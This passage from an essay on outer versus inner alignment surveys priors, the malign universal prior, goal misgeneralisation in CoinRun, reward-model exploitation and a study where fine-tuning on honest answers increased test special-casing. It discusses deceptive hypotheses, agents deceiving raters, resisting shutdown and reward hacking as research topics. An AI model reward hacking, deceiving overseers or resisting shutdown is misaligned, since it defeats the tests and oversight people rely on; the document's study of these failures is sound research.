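| Second | B | 0.5 | 0.084 | 0.544 | 0.405 |

The second pair of rewards comes from a general rule. To replace the reference $\pi_0$ with another reference $\pi_0'$, change the reward to

$$r'(y)=r(y)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_0'(y)}$$

Substituting this into $J$ cancels $\pi_0'$, so every policy keeps exactly the same score. For example, a policy that always answers A scores −0.223 with either designer. Only the product of the two factors matters, as with the ticket buyer's probabilities and utilities.

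The two rewards rank the answers in opposite orders. Someone who looked only at the rewards would conclude that the first designer wanted B and the second wanted A. The second designer might also deny having a prior. *Advantage Matching* (2026) notes that when the reference is uniform, the method is the same as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which people usually describe as adding a bonus for varied behaviour.

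A defender of the objective-only definition can point out that the match holds only at one value of $\beta$. If both designers halve it, the first designer's model answers B 65% of the time, and the second's answers A 68% of the time. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the first model always answers B and the second always answers A. The rewards favour different answers under harder optimisation, much as $R_{\text{exit}}$ and $R_{\text{red}}$ differ once there are blue doors.

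No finite reward can make a model give an answer that has zero probability under the reference, because zero times any finite number is zero. An answer with a reference probability of one in a billion needs a reward about $20.7\beta$ higher than the usual answer's to become equally likely. *SAGE* (2026) describes a milder form of this problem in training models to reason, where unusual but correct solutions stay rare even though they earn the reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the converse, that the best policy gives every option some probability if the reference does, and presents this as protection against a model that repeats itself. This is less welcome for safety, because with $\beta=1$ and a reward of −10, a harmful answer that the reference gives 1% of the time still turns up about once in two million answers.

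*Advantage Matching* notes that for any $\beta$ above zero, each prompt has exactly one best policy. This applies only to prompts that occur in training. On other prompts the developers compute neither the reward nor the penalty, so all ways of answering them are still tied. The result therefore doesn't settle whether every optimal policy has to be aligned or only some optimal policy.

### Reward as evidence

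Without the penalty, the best policy would give only the top-scoring answer, however narrow its lead. Many people regard the penalty as a practical fix for this. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that it has a deeper justification. They treat the reference model as a prior over texts and the reward as evidence. With $Z$ for the constant that makes the probabilities of $\pi^*$ sum to 1, the training objective becomes

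$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so raising the score means moving the model closer to $\pi^*$, which is the Bayesian update of the reference on the evidence.

For example, subtracting 1 from both of the first designer's rewards makes them −1 and 0 without changing the result. Exponentiating gives 0.37 and 1, which one can read as the chances that a reviewer approves A and B. Out of 100 drafts from the reference model, 80 are A and 20 are B. The reviewer approves about 29 of the A's and all 20 B's, so A makes up about 60% of the approved answers, as in the table.

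On this reading, asking whether the reward alone is aligned is a bit like asking what a piece of evidence proves without any background beliefs. That supports the prior-inclusive definition, at least for this method of training. One could object that the penalty only makes up for things the reward leaves out, such as fluency or variety, and that a designer who wrote those into the reward wouldn't need the penalty. But if the penalty makes up for these omissions, the reference model supplies part of the objective, which is awkward for a definition that excludes it.

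The Bayesian reading also assumes that the network can get close to $\pi^*$. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only mark an answer as valid or invalid. If the network can't represent the ideal mixture of valid answers, it may still be able to give a single valid answer nearly every time. With a small $\beta$, training favours that narrow policy, even though the penalty was meant to preserve the reference model's variety. The trade between reward and reference still leaves every policy's score unchanged, but the trained model approximates the Bayesian answer poorly.

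### Why a general prior might favour manipulation

The most heated argument about priors and outer alignment concerns the Solomonoff prior, which is an idealised one. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, describes it as a weighting of all the programs that output strings, in which each additional bit in a program's description halves its weight. The prior is universal, meaning that it gives some weight to every computable hypothesis. To predict what comes next in a sequence, one keeps the programs that have reproduced the sequence so far and averages their predictions by weight.

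Christiano argued that such a predictor might be open to manipulation. Suppose it has to predict the images from a camera on Earth. One program could specify the laws of physics and then the camera's position in space and time, which may take many bits. Another could specify a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings might work out that someone elsewhere makes important decisions with the universal prior, and write out strings that match that person's data to gain influence. Because they could concentrate on strings that matter to somebody, the second program might need fewer bits to arrive at the camera's data than the first, which has to pick out the camera from everything else in the universe.

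If the honest program is 1,000 bits long and the other is 990, the other has 1,024 times the weight. These odds hold as long as both programs predict correctly. The beings could predict correctly for years and then give a false answer at a moment that suited them.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises an obvious weak point in the argument. No program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program can't, strictly speaking, use it or simulate anyone who does. A defender has to argue that approximations are enough. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, had a different doubt. If the prior is a good guide to what is true, and it gives real weight to the possibility that outside beings control the data, then perhaps people should do the same and not regard this as an attack. Wyeth later changed his mind somewhat.

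### Hubinger and Finnveden on prediction

Hubinger used the argument in his overview of 11 safety proposals. Two of them rely on prediction. In one, developers train a system only on science and engineering problems. In the other, people study the inside of a trained predictor to learn what it knows. He treated optimal prediction as Bayesian inference on the universal prior. If that prior is malign, a perfect predictor is dangerous, and prediction is not outer aligned.

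Finnveden disagreed in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*. He first pointed out that imitating a human means predicting what the human would do and then doing it. Imitative amplification, which Hubinger thought was probably outer aligned, therefore depends on prediction as much as the two proposals Hubinger rejected.

Finnveden's main argument uses Hubinger's footnote, which requires the best possible loss on all the data the model ever encounters. Different universal priors lead to different predictions, so some do better than others on those data. To manipulate, a hypothesis has to give a wrong answer at some point, which lowers its accuracy. The best predictor therefore cannot mislead, provided each question has a single best answer. Where several answers are equally good, Hubinger's definition requires every combination of them to be safe, and one can check this without considering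 the prior.

Finnveden concluded that malign priors are an inner alignment problem. He thought the problem closely resembled the worry that a learner's inductive biases will favour a deceptive mesa-optimiser. Shah agreed and offered a simpler argument. Inference from the universal prior is a learning process, and with infinite data it stops being malign in the usual sense, whichever programming language defines the prior. The danger arises while the data is still finite, when a manipulative hypothesis might take over. Shah still expected the science system to be outer misaligned for another reason, since the best way to do science might include seizing computers and laboratories.

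Finnveden is right about what Hubinger's definition implies. But a developer can't identify the model that would predict best on data nobody has collected yet, and Finnveden himself says it is hard to tell whether a model is optimal. A manipulative hypothesis can do well on both training and test data.

A commenter on Finnveden's post questioned whether "prediction" is a well-defined problem. Finding the most probable model under a given prior is well defined, and so is minimising squared error plus a penalty, so one can ask whether either objective is outer aligned. The first may not be if the prior is the universal prior. On this view, an objective must discourage mesa-optimisers to be outer aligned, so outer and inner alignment are no longer clearly separate. The commenter also tried a definition like Finnveden's and found that it made the whole problem of predicting the future part of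 inner alignment.

Wentworth gave an example in which even a correct prediction is dangerous. A villain, Dr Nefarious, wants to influence an AI system, and someone asks the system what he will do. A correct answer lets him steer the people who rely on it through his choice of actions, while a wrong answer is useless. Wentworth thought this was an outer alignment failure, despite looking like an inner one, because nobody has worked out what the system should do.

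Demski replied that a problem could be both. He thought that he, Wentworth and Hubinger agreed that someone has to solve the problem of malign priors, and disagreed only about how to classify it. He also thought this problem differed from most questions about the quality of a prior, where it is enough for errors to be small on average or become infrequent. A manipulative hypothesis might cause a catastrophe with the only error it ever makes.

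### Letting people supply the prior

A network's implicit prior may lead it to generalise quite differently from a person who had studied the same data. Christiano proposed "learning the prior", a way to choose the prior on purpose.

In the simplest version of his proposal, people judge a document $Z$ of a few pages that contains general claims about the world. They estimate how plausible $Z$ is before seeing the data, and how probable each recorded answer $y$ to a question $x$ would be if $Z$ were true. The developers train a network to imitate the second kind of judgement, so that they can apply it to billions of examples, and search for the document that maximises

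$$\log P_{\text{human}}(Z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P_{\text{human}}(y\mid x,Z)$$

This is the formula for finding the most probable model, with the signs reversed and with people supplying both probabilities. People then use the chosen document to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a network learns from those answers to predict how people would answer the rest.

In the maze, one document might describe the task as reaching the exit and another as reaching anything red. Both fit the red-door data. People would probably find the first more plausible and label blue-door mazes accordingly. But the developers need examples of the new questions, here blue-door mazes, for people to label. The method therefore turns a human prior into training data from the deployment distribution. A commenter noted that a network could still give a catastrophic answer so rarely that nobody saw one in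 training, and Christiano agreed that the method guarantees good answers only on average.

To compete with ordinary training on hard problems, the document would have to hold about as much knowledge as the network. Christiano suggested making it enormous and having AI systems help people judge it. He later worried that it would look a lot like the parameters of a neural network, and that the proposal might in some sense just reframe the original problem. *Notes on Learning the Prior* criticises the idea strongly but tries to balance scepticism with optimism.

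### A world model inside the objective

Wentworth had another reason to include the prior. When an agent maximises the expected value of $u(X)$, $X$ is a variable in the agent's model of the world, so without a model the formula doesn't specify anything in the world to maximise. This argument doesn't depend on ties or exchanges.

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, made a world model an explicit requirement in *Reframing inner alignment* (2022). He credited the basic idea to Wentworth, although he couldn't find a place where Wentworth had published it. The first task is to define a function $J$ that gives every policy a score, such that any policy close to the best score is desirable:

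$$\big|J(\pi)-\max_{\pi'}J(\pi')\big|<\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\;\pi\text{ is desirable}$$

The second task is to find a policy that probably comes that close. $J$ covers everything a policy might do, even in situations that never arise in training, so it must contain a formal model of the world the policy acts in.

Suppose the designers believe 5% of future mazes will have blue doors, and let $J$ be the average exit reward under that belief. The red-seeker then scores at most 0.95, and fails if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.05, even if all the training mazes had red doors. The designers' beliefs about deployment replace the training distribution in the definition. The learner's prior discussed above is a preference among policies, whereas this prior is a set of beliefs about worlds that the designers use to score policies. For a system that only predicts, the two kinds of prior are the same, because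 its possible models are hypotheses about the world.

Erik Jenner objected in the comments that this moves most of what people call inner alignment into the first task. A deceptive policy might notice a small difference between the model and reality, behave well in the model, and cause a disaster when deployed. To rule this out, the designers would have to define the environment so precisely that the task seemed "hopelessly intractable" to him.

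Dalrymple accepted that this was a weakness, but he thought it much easier to match a predictive model to reality than to write down human values. He also suggested that the size of the gap between the model and reality limits the risk. If no event's probability is off by more than one percentage point, the gap can add at most one percentage point to the chance of disaster. Designers could narrow the gap by using a set of models and judging each policy by the model in which it does worst.

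The bound is correct if the distance covers whole histories of the world under the policy in question. It is much weaker if the model is off by 1% at each step, because the total error could reach 63% over 100 steps. The policies that matter most would also change the world in ways we have little data on. So Dalrymple's reply gives the designers a clear target, but it does not resolve Jenner's doubt about whether they can reach it. Jenner was more optimistic about outcomes that don't require such strong guarantees.

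### Priors that nobody wrote

A designer can choose and inspect a reference model, a penalty or a formal world model, but not most of a neural network's prior. Demski observed that a prior would turn learning into a well-defined optimisation problem, but that this is usually so impractical that machine-learning practitioners often don't consider what their prior might be. Even if they wrote one down, they would probably need ordinary training methods to approximate it. Hubinger added that a neural network's prior might be malign even if the universal prior isn't, and he wasn't sure the two were closely related. *How likely are malign priors over objectives* also says that people understand such biases poorly.

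Saying that designers *specify* this prior therefore stretches the word. Wentworth's side can answer that designers don't write every part of the objective either. A reward model trained on human comparisons is a network that nobody fully understands, and most people still count it as part of the objective. But developers can get a score from the reward model for any answer they give it. To learn how much an architecture and optimiser favour one function over another, they generally have to train many networks and count how often each function results.

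The boundary between the prior and the data also depends on the stage of training. When developers train a model with rewards, the reference model's habits act as a prior. But those habits came partly from the text it learned from earlier, which developers can change.

Adam Shimi, another commenter on Demski's post, agreed that the objective, data and prior belong together. But he thought choosing them precisely enough to allow only good outcomes would be about as hard as specifying the exact result one wants. He expected inner alignment to remain a useful idea because people can't be that precise.

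A more basic difficulty is that the prior-inclusive definition counts only failures of search as inner failures, so applying it requires distinguishing the search from the prior. Demski remarks that the two "can blend together" into inductive bias. In the linear models that Zhai and colleagues studied, there are many perfect solutions, but gradient descent from a given starting point always reaches the same one. This can be described as a prior in favour of that solution or as a search that never reaches the others. If the solution is harmful, it is an outer failure under the first description and an inner failure under the second.

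## Treating distribution shift as a separate problem

If the objective, the data and the prior all belong to outer alignment, inner alignment covers only failures of search. The people who coined the term had a different kind of failure in mind. In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) describes a framing that he developed with Hubinger and two other co-authors while working on their 2019 paper. Training selects a mesa-optimiser for its score, so we can expect it to do well on the training distribution. In new situations, it may stop working, like a maze agent that walks into walls when the doors turn blue, or it may stay competent but pursue something other than the training objective, like the red-seeker.

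Both agents score poorly, but Mikulik thought the competent one was generally more dangerous because it might stop people from shutting it down, if its abilities still work in situations where people try to. He therefore proposed measuring robustness along two axes, one for abilities and one for goals. More robustness is not always better, because we might prefer some systems to be totally confused in a new situation than to skilfully pursue the wrong goal.

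A commenter on Wentworth's post about inner alignment failures used this history to argue that the term "inner alignment" exists to pick out one kind of generalisation failure, so a definition that moves generalisation into outer alignment defeats the term's purpose. Wentworth's amended formula partly answers this objection by listing generalisation error separately. But it has a single term for all such errors, and Mikulik argued that they are not all alike. A commenter on *2-D Robustness* argued that the distinction matters in practice because failures of ability may disappear as systems get larger, while failures of goal may get worse.

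It can be hard to tell a failure of ability from a failure of goal. Mikulik conceded that there was no obvious way to measure his two axes, and one reader asked for an example of the first kind of failure that could not be redescribed as the second. Another commenter suggested robots that plan by searching through possible paths. In unfamiliar terrain, the search may be too weak to find a good path, even though the robot still scores its options with the reward its engineers wrote. But someone who assumed the robot planned perfectly, and inferred its goal from its behaviour, would infer a different reward. The commenter accepted this but replied that people usually have evidence besides behaviour. For example, they can train the system a little further and see what changes.

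### What each division puts where

In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger turned the two axes into definitions. An agent is *objective robust* if perfect pursuit of the goal one infers from its behaviour would do nothing bad by the standard of the training objective. It is *capability robust* if it pursues that inferred goal well even in deployment. The terms fit together as follows:

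$$\text{outer alignment}+\text{objective robustness}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{intent alignment}$$

$$\text{intent alignment}+\text{capability robustness}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{no harmful actions}$$

Inner alignment, which Hubinger restricts here to mesa-optimisers, is one way to achieve objective robustness. If the designers wrote $R_{\text{exit}}$, the red-seeker lacks objective robustness whether or not it plans.

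A reviewer of the post doubted the implication about harmful actions, because a well-meaning AI researcher may unwittingly build a dangerous system, and it isn't clear in what sense that researcher lacks ability. The reviewer also pointed out that no agent can do well on every possible distribution, so capability robustness needs some limit on which distributions may appear in deployment.

Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco raised a further problem in 2021. If the method for inferring an agent's goal never counts any behaviour as a mistake, the inferred goal is just to do whatever the agent does. Every agent achieves that goal perfectly, so failures of ability are impossible by definition. If the method does allow for mistakes, someone has to decide which behaviour is a mistake and which reflects a strange preference. Koch and Langosco called Hubinger's scheme the objective-focused approach and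 contrasted it with a generalisation-focused approach that they took from Rohin Shah.

In a 2020 reply to Wentworth, Shah proposed dividing alignment by distribution. Outer alignment means that the reward encourages good behaviour on the training distribution, and inner alignment, or robustness, means that the learned policy behaves well on the deployment distribution. In his view, only inner alignment matters in the end, and outer alignment is a means to it. He also offered a variant in which the deployed policy need only avoid catastrophe. Good behaviour in training then shows that the agent is useful, and the absence of catastrophes shows that it is safe. In the version that Koch and Langosco described, the agent must avoid catastrophe on every input.

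They argued for this approach on the grounds that how an objective would score behaviour outside the training distribution doesn't affect the model that training produces, as the two maze rewards show. The same objection appears in the discussion of *Refactoring Alignment (attempt #2)* (2021), along with possible replies. Developers might rule out the unwanted generalisations with enough data or a learner that has suitable biases, or an inner alignment technique might supply the information that the training scores lack. On either reply, a correct reward for unseen situations still does nothing by itself.

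Shah's division is not simply the opposite of Wentworth's, since both put the training distribution into outer alignment. Wentworth originally required every policy that does well in training to do well in deployment too. Shah requires only good behaviour in training and leaves the shift to inner alignment. So for the red-door maze they reach opposite verdicts:

| Failure | Wentworth's original definition | Hubinger | Shah |
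|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on the exit reward heads for red things in blue-door mazes | Outer | Objective robustness | Inner |
| Agent trained on the red reward does the same | Outer | Outer | Inner |
| Agent trained on the exit reward stands still when no door is red | Outer | Capability robustness | Inner, or no failure if standing still is harmless |
| Agent deceives its raters during training because they reward it | Outer | Outer | Outer |

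Shah's definition is the easiest of the three to check, but under it, the red reward isn't an outer failure until a blue door appears in training.

### The coin at the end of the level

Two years later, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments relevant to the argument, mostly with simple video games. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only thing that earns points. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Then they put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

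An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so the raw success rate can mislead. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the same reward but with the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000 of the 100,000, made the agents go for the coin much more often. Adam Shimi noted that it cut the failures to about a third.

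*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with a different change, placing the training coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level. The agent went for coins anywhere in the level, including the 80% where it had never seen one. The data therefore only had to separate the coin from the wall, and the network's biases extended the goal to the rest of the level.

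This doesn't always work so easily. In a maze where the training cheese was always in the top right corner, agents later went to the corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a larger region around the corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line was tested with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line was in its way. This test is close to the red-door maze, and the agent mostly went by colour rather than shape.

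The CoinRun agent also shows how hard it can be to say what an agent's goal is. One part of it chooses actions and another estimates future reward. The estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place where its estimates were highest. Its goal can be described as moving right, based on its actions, or as reaching the wall, based on its reward estimates.

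To separate goals from abilities more formally, the researchers tested whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some goal or by a fixed rule for reacting to each observation. They count an agent as misgeneralising its goal if it gets low reward and its path is more probable under the goal explanation than under the fixed-rule one. On artificial paths in a small grid world, the probability that the agent was goal-directed was 0.9999 for paths that led to the goal's old location and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. Mikulik's distinction is therefore measurable in at least one toy case, but the calculation requires a prior over goals and quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

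They had a simpler test for telling a bad goal from a bad reward, which was to check how the agent scores on its training reward. An agent that exploits a bad reward scores highly, while one that has misgeneralised scores poorly. This works for CoinRun, where it is obvious how the reward applies when the coin is moved, but not where the training objective gives no score in the new situation, as with many prompts to GPT-3.

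### Training on the situations an agent handles worst

Although 2% of levels can change a learned goal, a few unusual examples may not always be enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which the intended goal and some proxy for it call for different behaviour, and let $\varepsilon$ be how far below the best average score the optimiser may stop. If scores run from 0 to 1, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most $\alpha$ on average, so training can end with that agent when $\alpha\le\varepsilon$. In the maze with one blue door in a thousand, the red-seeker loses 0.001, so an optimiser that stops within 0.01 of the best score may stop at that agent.

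Their remedy replaces the average score with regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible policy on a given level. Write $V(\pi;\theta)$ for the average score of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta),\qquad \text{choose } \pi \text{ to minimise } \max_{\theta}G(\pi;\theta)$$

The red-seeker fails in blue-door mazes that the exit-seeker would solve, so its largest regret is 1, however rare those mazes are. If the agent can see which level it is in, a perfect policy would have no regret on any level. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that ideal has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, and therefore on any deployment distribution over those levels.

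Minimising regret is different from maximising the worst score. If one maze has no way out, every agent scores 0 there, so the worst score is 0 for both the exit-seeker and the red-seeker. Their regret in that maze is also 0, so the maze does not affect a comparison of their largest regrets.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in a corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and in the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. With ordinary training on random levels, agents misgeneralised until the levels that separate the two goals made up about 10% of training, or about 1% in the dish world. The regret-based methods store the levels on which the agent seems to fall furthest short of the best achievable score, and train it on those. In the corner world, all of these methods worked when 1%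 of levels separated the goals. The strongest version, which could also edit levels and was given the best achievable score on each, was robust at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

More realistic versions of the editing method were less reliable. When the method had to estimate the best achievable score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the world of keys and chests. An agent there rarely gets a high score by chance on the levels that matter, so the method underestimates how much the agent could improve. When no training level separates the two goals, the method works only if its edits can create one that does.

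It is hard to say whether this remedy changes the objective or the data, because minimax regret can be described either as a new objective or as the old reward on a training distribution that an adversary keeps adjusting. The guarantee also depends on the reward being right on the levels the adversary finds, and the researchers acknowledge that it may be wrong there. With Alice's reward of +100 for lava, a robot that avoids lava has high regret, so the adversary would choose maps with lava until the robot learned to drive into it. This method of handling distribution shift therefore first needs something like Hubinger's outer alignment, meaning a reward that is correct in every situation the adversary can produce.

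### When the objective is itself learned

A few lines of code can define the reward in CoinRun, but when developers train a language model on human preferences, the reward usually comes from a reward model. That model has its own training distribution, which the policy can leave. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the reward model learns from answers that an early version of the policy wrote, but then has to score the answers of a policy that keeps changing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this shift the alignment analogue of covariate shift. The reward model's generalisation gap is the drop in how well it predicts preferences when it scores the optimised policy's answers.

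*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a learned reward can have a small error on its data and still lead to a bad policy. A low enough error guarantees a good policy, but for any fixed error above zero, the policy can be bad under some data distributions.

Suppose, for example, that 999 of every 1,000 answers in the data are plain, with a true value of 0.6, and the remaining one is flattering, with a true value of 0. The reward model scores the plain answers correctly but gives the flattering one a 1, so its average error on the data is only 0.001. A policy that maximises the learned reward will always flatter, and the true value of its answers falls from 0.6 to 0.

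The penalty for diverging from a reference model helps only if it is strong enough. Under the formula $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, if the reference model flatters in one of every 1,000 answers, the trained model flatters in 5% of its answers at $\beta=0.1$ and 75% at $\beta=0.05$. Fluri and colleagues proved that the mismatch can persist under such penalties.

Similar things happen in practice. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept exploiting this until training collapsed. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes generalisation to new prompts, answers and policies as the central obstacle in reward modelling.

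The apologies are a case of distribution shift for the reward model but not for the policy. Such answers were rare in the reward model's data, or common only alongside other good qualities, and it generalised badly to them. The policy apologised during its own training, and the reward model scored the apologies highly. By the test from the CoinRun work, the problem is therefore a bad reward, not a misgeneralised goal. Hubinger's definition gives the same result if the objective is the learned reward. If the objective is what the raters would have said, the reward was right in principle and a network failed to learn it. Shah's definition is similarly ambiguous, because the "training distribution" could be the answers that people compared or the answers that the policy wrote later.

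I think the most natural description is that the reward model's robustness failure is the policy's outer alignment failure.

A learned reward model is awkward for the objective-only definition because it was itself trained with its own objective, data and prior. Even someone who defines outer alignment by the policy's objective alone therefore has to include the data and prior behind the reward model.

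Some proposed remedies treat the problem as distribution shift. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* retrains the reward model as the policy changes, with importance weights that favour comparisons resembling the policy's current answers. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks, though it requires knowing how probable each recorded answer was under the early policy. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead kept adapting the reward model to the policy's latest answers, and the policy improved faster as measured by the true reward. Both methods correct the policy's objective by changing how a separate network, the reward model, uses data.

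### Whether separate names lead to separate remedies

Defenders of a separate category often argue that it helps developers choose the right fix, which is better feedback for a bad objective and broader data for bad generalisation. The maze example supports this argument. Adding blue doors and stray red objects helps if the designers wrote $R_{\text{exit}}$, but if they wrote $R_{\text{red}}$, it only trains the agent more firmly to seek red things.

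Wentworth's side can reply that changing the data fixed the problem in CoinRun, and that choosing the data is part of specifying the task. The designers had to notice that "get the coin" and "go right" coincided in every level and know which one they meant, which is much the same work as writing a reward. *Broadening the training set for alignment* similarly describes its proposal as choosing training data for both the inner and outer alignment problems, and adds that the distinction between the two isn't clean.

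The reply shows that the remedies overlap, but not that the diagnosis is useless. Moving the coin worked because the training objective already rewarded reaching the coin wherever it was. If it had rewarded reaching the right-hand wall instead, the same 2,000 levels would not have helped. Developers therefore have to know whether the reward is right in the new levels before they add them, and under the objective-only definition this is the question of outer alignment.

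Other remedies better support a separate category because they respond to unfamiliarity itself. In the 2023 CoinRun work, an agent kept learning in the altered levels without reward information, and it went back for coins in situations where the standard agent stayed stuck. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention work by Trinh and others in which an agent can ask an expert for help, at a penalty, when it seems to be in an unfamiliar situation. Neither approach would do much about an agent that learned to deceive its raters on familiar inputs.

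Asking for help depends on noticing that something has changed. When Trinh and colleagues tested it on CoinRun and a maze, sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did worse than a simple rule that the agent asks for help when it has spent a while on a level without solving it. A detector may not flag a coin in the middle of a level, because the agent has seen coins, platforms and enemies many times and only their arrangement is new.

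## Experiments that vary the objective, the data or the prior separately

In the CoinRun experiments, researchers kept the reward and changed the data. Others have kept the data and changed the reward, or kept both and changed what the network had learned beforehand. Such experiments can show whether the objective alone determines how a model behaves, and whether a definition of outer alignment separates training runs that end well from runs that end badly. They can't show which definition is correct, because a definition only settles what to call the result. If a definition classifies two runs the same way but only one of them produces a bad model, the definition may still be a sensible use of words, but it won't help a developer choose between the runs.

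### Wrong rewards and good behaviour

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from recordings of earlier behaviour and can't try anything out for itself. Each recorded step consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) kept the recorded states and actions but replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. They trained about 16,000 agents, using five algorithms and dozens of datasets from simulated robots, with ten random seeds per setting.

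One of the robots is a hopper that should move forward as fast as possible without falling over. On several hopper datasets, agents with the wrong rewards did better than both the policy that produced the recordings and an agent that simply imitated them. A few did better than agents with the true reward.

The explanation lies partly in the algorithms, which are pessimistic. They assign a low value to actions that lead outside the recordings, because nothing in the data shows what would happen there. Write $\tilde r$ for the reward in the dataset, right or wrong, $V_{\tilde r}(\pi)$ for the total that a policy $\pi$ earns by it, and $\mu$ for the distribution of recorded states and actions. Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

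$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to }\pi\text{ never leaving the support of }\mu$$

The rest of the explanation is in the recordings. A hopper recording stops when the robot falls, so a policy has to keep the robot upright to stay among recorded states for long. If every policy that meets this constraint is good, the reward makes little difference. An imitator doesn't get this benefit, because it copies one action at a time, including those that led to falls.

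Other datasets gave no such protection. The recordings of a running robot called the half-cheetah all last 1,000 steps, however well it runs, so an agent can stay within the recorded behavior and still run badly. In most cases, agents trained on these recordings with wrong rewards did no better than agents that imitated them. The reward also mattered more when the recordings came from many different policies, because the agent then had many ways to stay within the data. Varied data, which helped in CoinRun, can therefore do harm when the reward is wrong.

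The comparison does not fully isolate the reward. The researchers removed the final transitions from the recordings for the wrong-reward runs on the hopper and a walking robot, which changed the data slightly. They also warn that data can be biased against the designer's intention, in which case even the right reward would not produce the right behaviour.

Under the objective-only definition, the reversed reward is outer misaligned, and the hopper stays upright only because the algorithm doesn't fully optimize it. The specification also fails under the data-inclusive definition. When all rewards are zero, every policy ties for the top score, including one that falls at once. The recordings kept the hopper upright, but adding them to the definition doesn't change the verdict. The specification can pass only under the prior-inclusive definition, if pessimism counts as a preference among policies.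 It then passes for some hopper datasets and fails for most of the half-cheetah ones, which matches the results.

One could instead count the pessimism as part of the objective, as one can with the penalty for leaving a reference model. But the pessimism penalty depends on which states and actions the recordings contain, so an objective that includes it can't be judged apart from the data. In a further test, Li and colleagues deleted all the unsafe steps from a set of recordings and ran two of the ordinary algorithms on the rest. Without a safety term in the reward, these algorithms achieved results comparable to those of the best specialised safety algorithms on most tasks.

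### Correct answers and more cheating

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, made sure that every training answer was one they wanted. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with several test cases, one of them wrong. A program could pass all the tests only by treating the wrong one as a special case, which they counted as reward hacking (getting a good score by exploiting how the work is measured). They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case, and 28% of its answers were hacks. They then used a language model judge and manual checks to select 146 honest answers, each with the reasoning that led to it.

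They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on these answers in two separate runs. When they left the instruction to pass the tests in the prompts, the model hacked less than before. When they removed the instruction, it hacked significantly more, even though all the answers were honest. Unlike in the red-door maze, the test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems.

The reasoning is the likely cause, since half of the reasoning texts mention the test cases and 32% state an intention to pass them. Training with an instruction to do this teaches the model to think about tests when asked, while training without it teaches the model to think about them unasked. Training on the same answers without the instruction raised the hacking rate of GPT-4o but lowered the rates of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started high. In every model, though, removing the instruction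 led to more hacking than keeping it.

Several commenters asked for a run on the answers without the reasoning, which would test the explanation directly, and the reply was that this would be valuable. The experiment covers only one kind of coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers don't think this mechanism explains why leading models hack today.

In a comment, Turner took the result as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Another commenter thought the result supported only the narrower claim that training on a line of reasoning makes that reasoning more common. Training could also, in this commenter's view, make an output more likely through a different computation from the one that first produced it.

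None of the three definitions easily makes this an outer alignment failure. The objective alone is not at fault, because a model that gave honest answers everywhere would never hack. Including the training distribution doesn't change this, since a perfect match to the filtered answers would rule out hacking on the test problems. Under Wentworth's amended formula, the cause would be generalisation from a small sample or incomplete optimisation. One commenter expected much longer training to reduce the hacking, but the post reports no such run.

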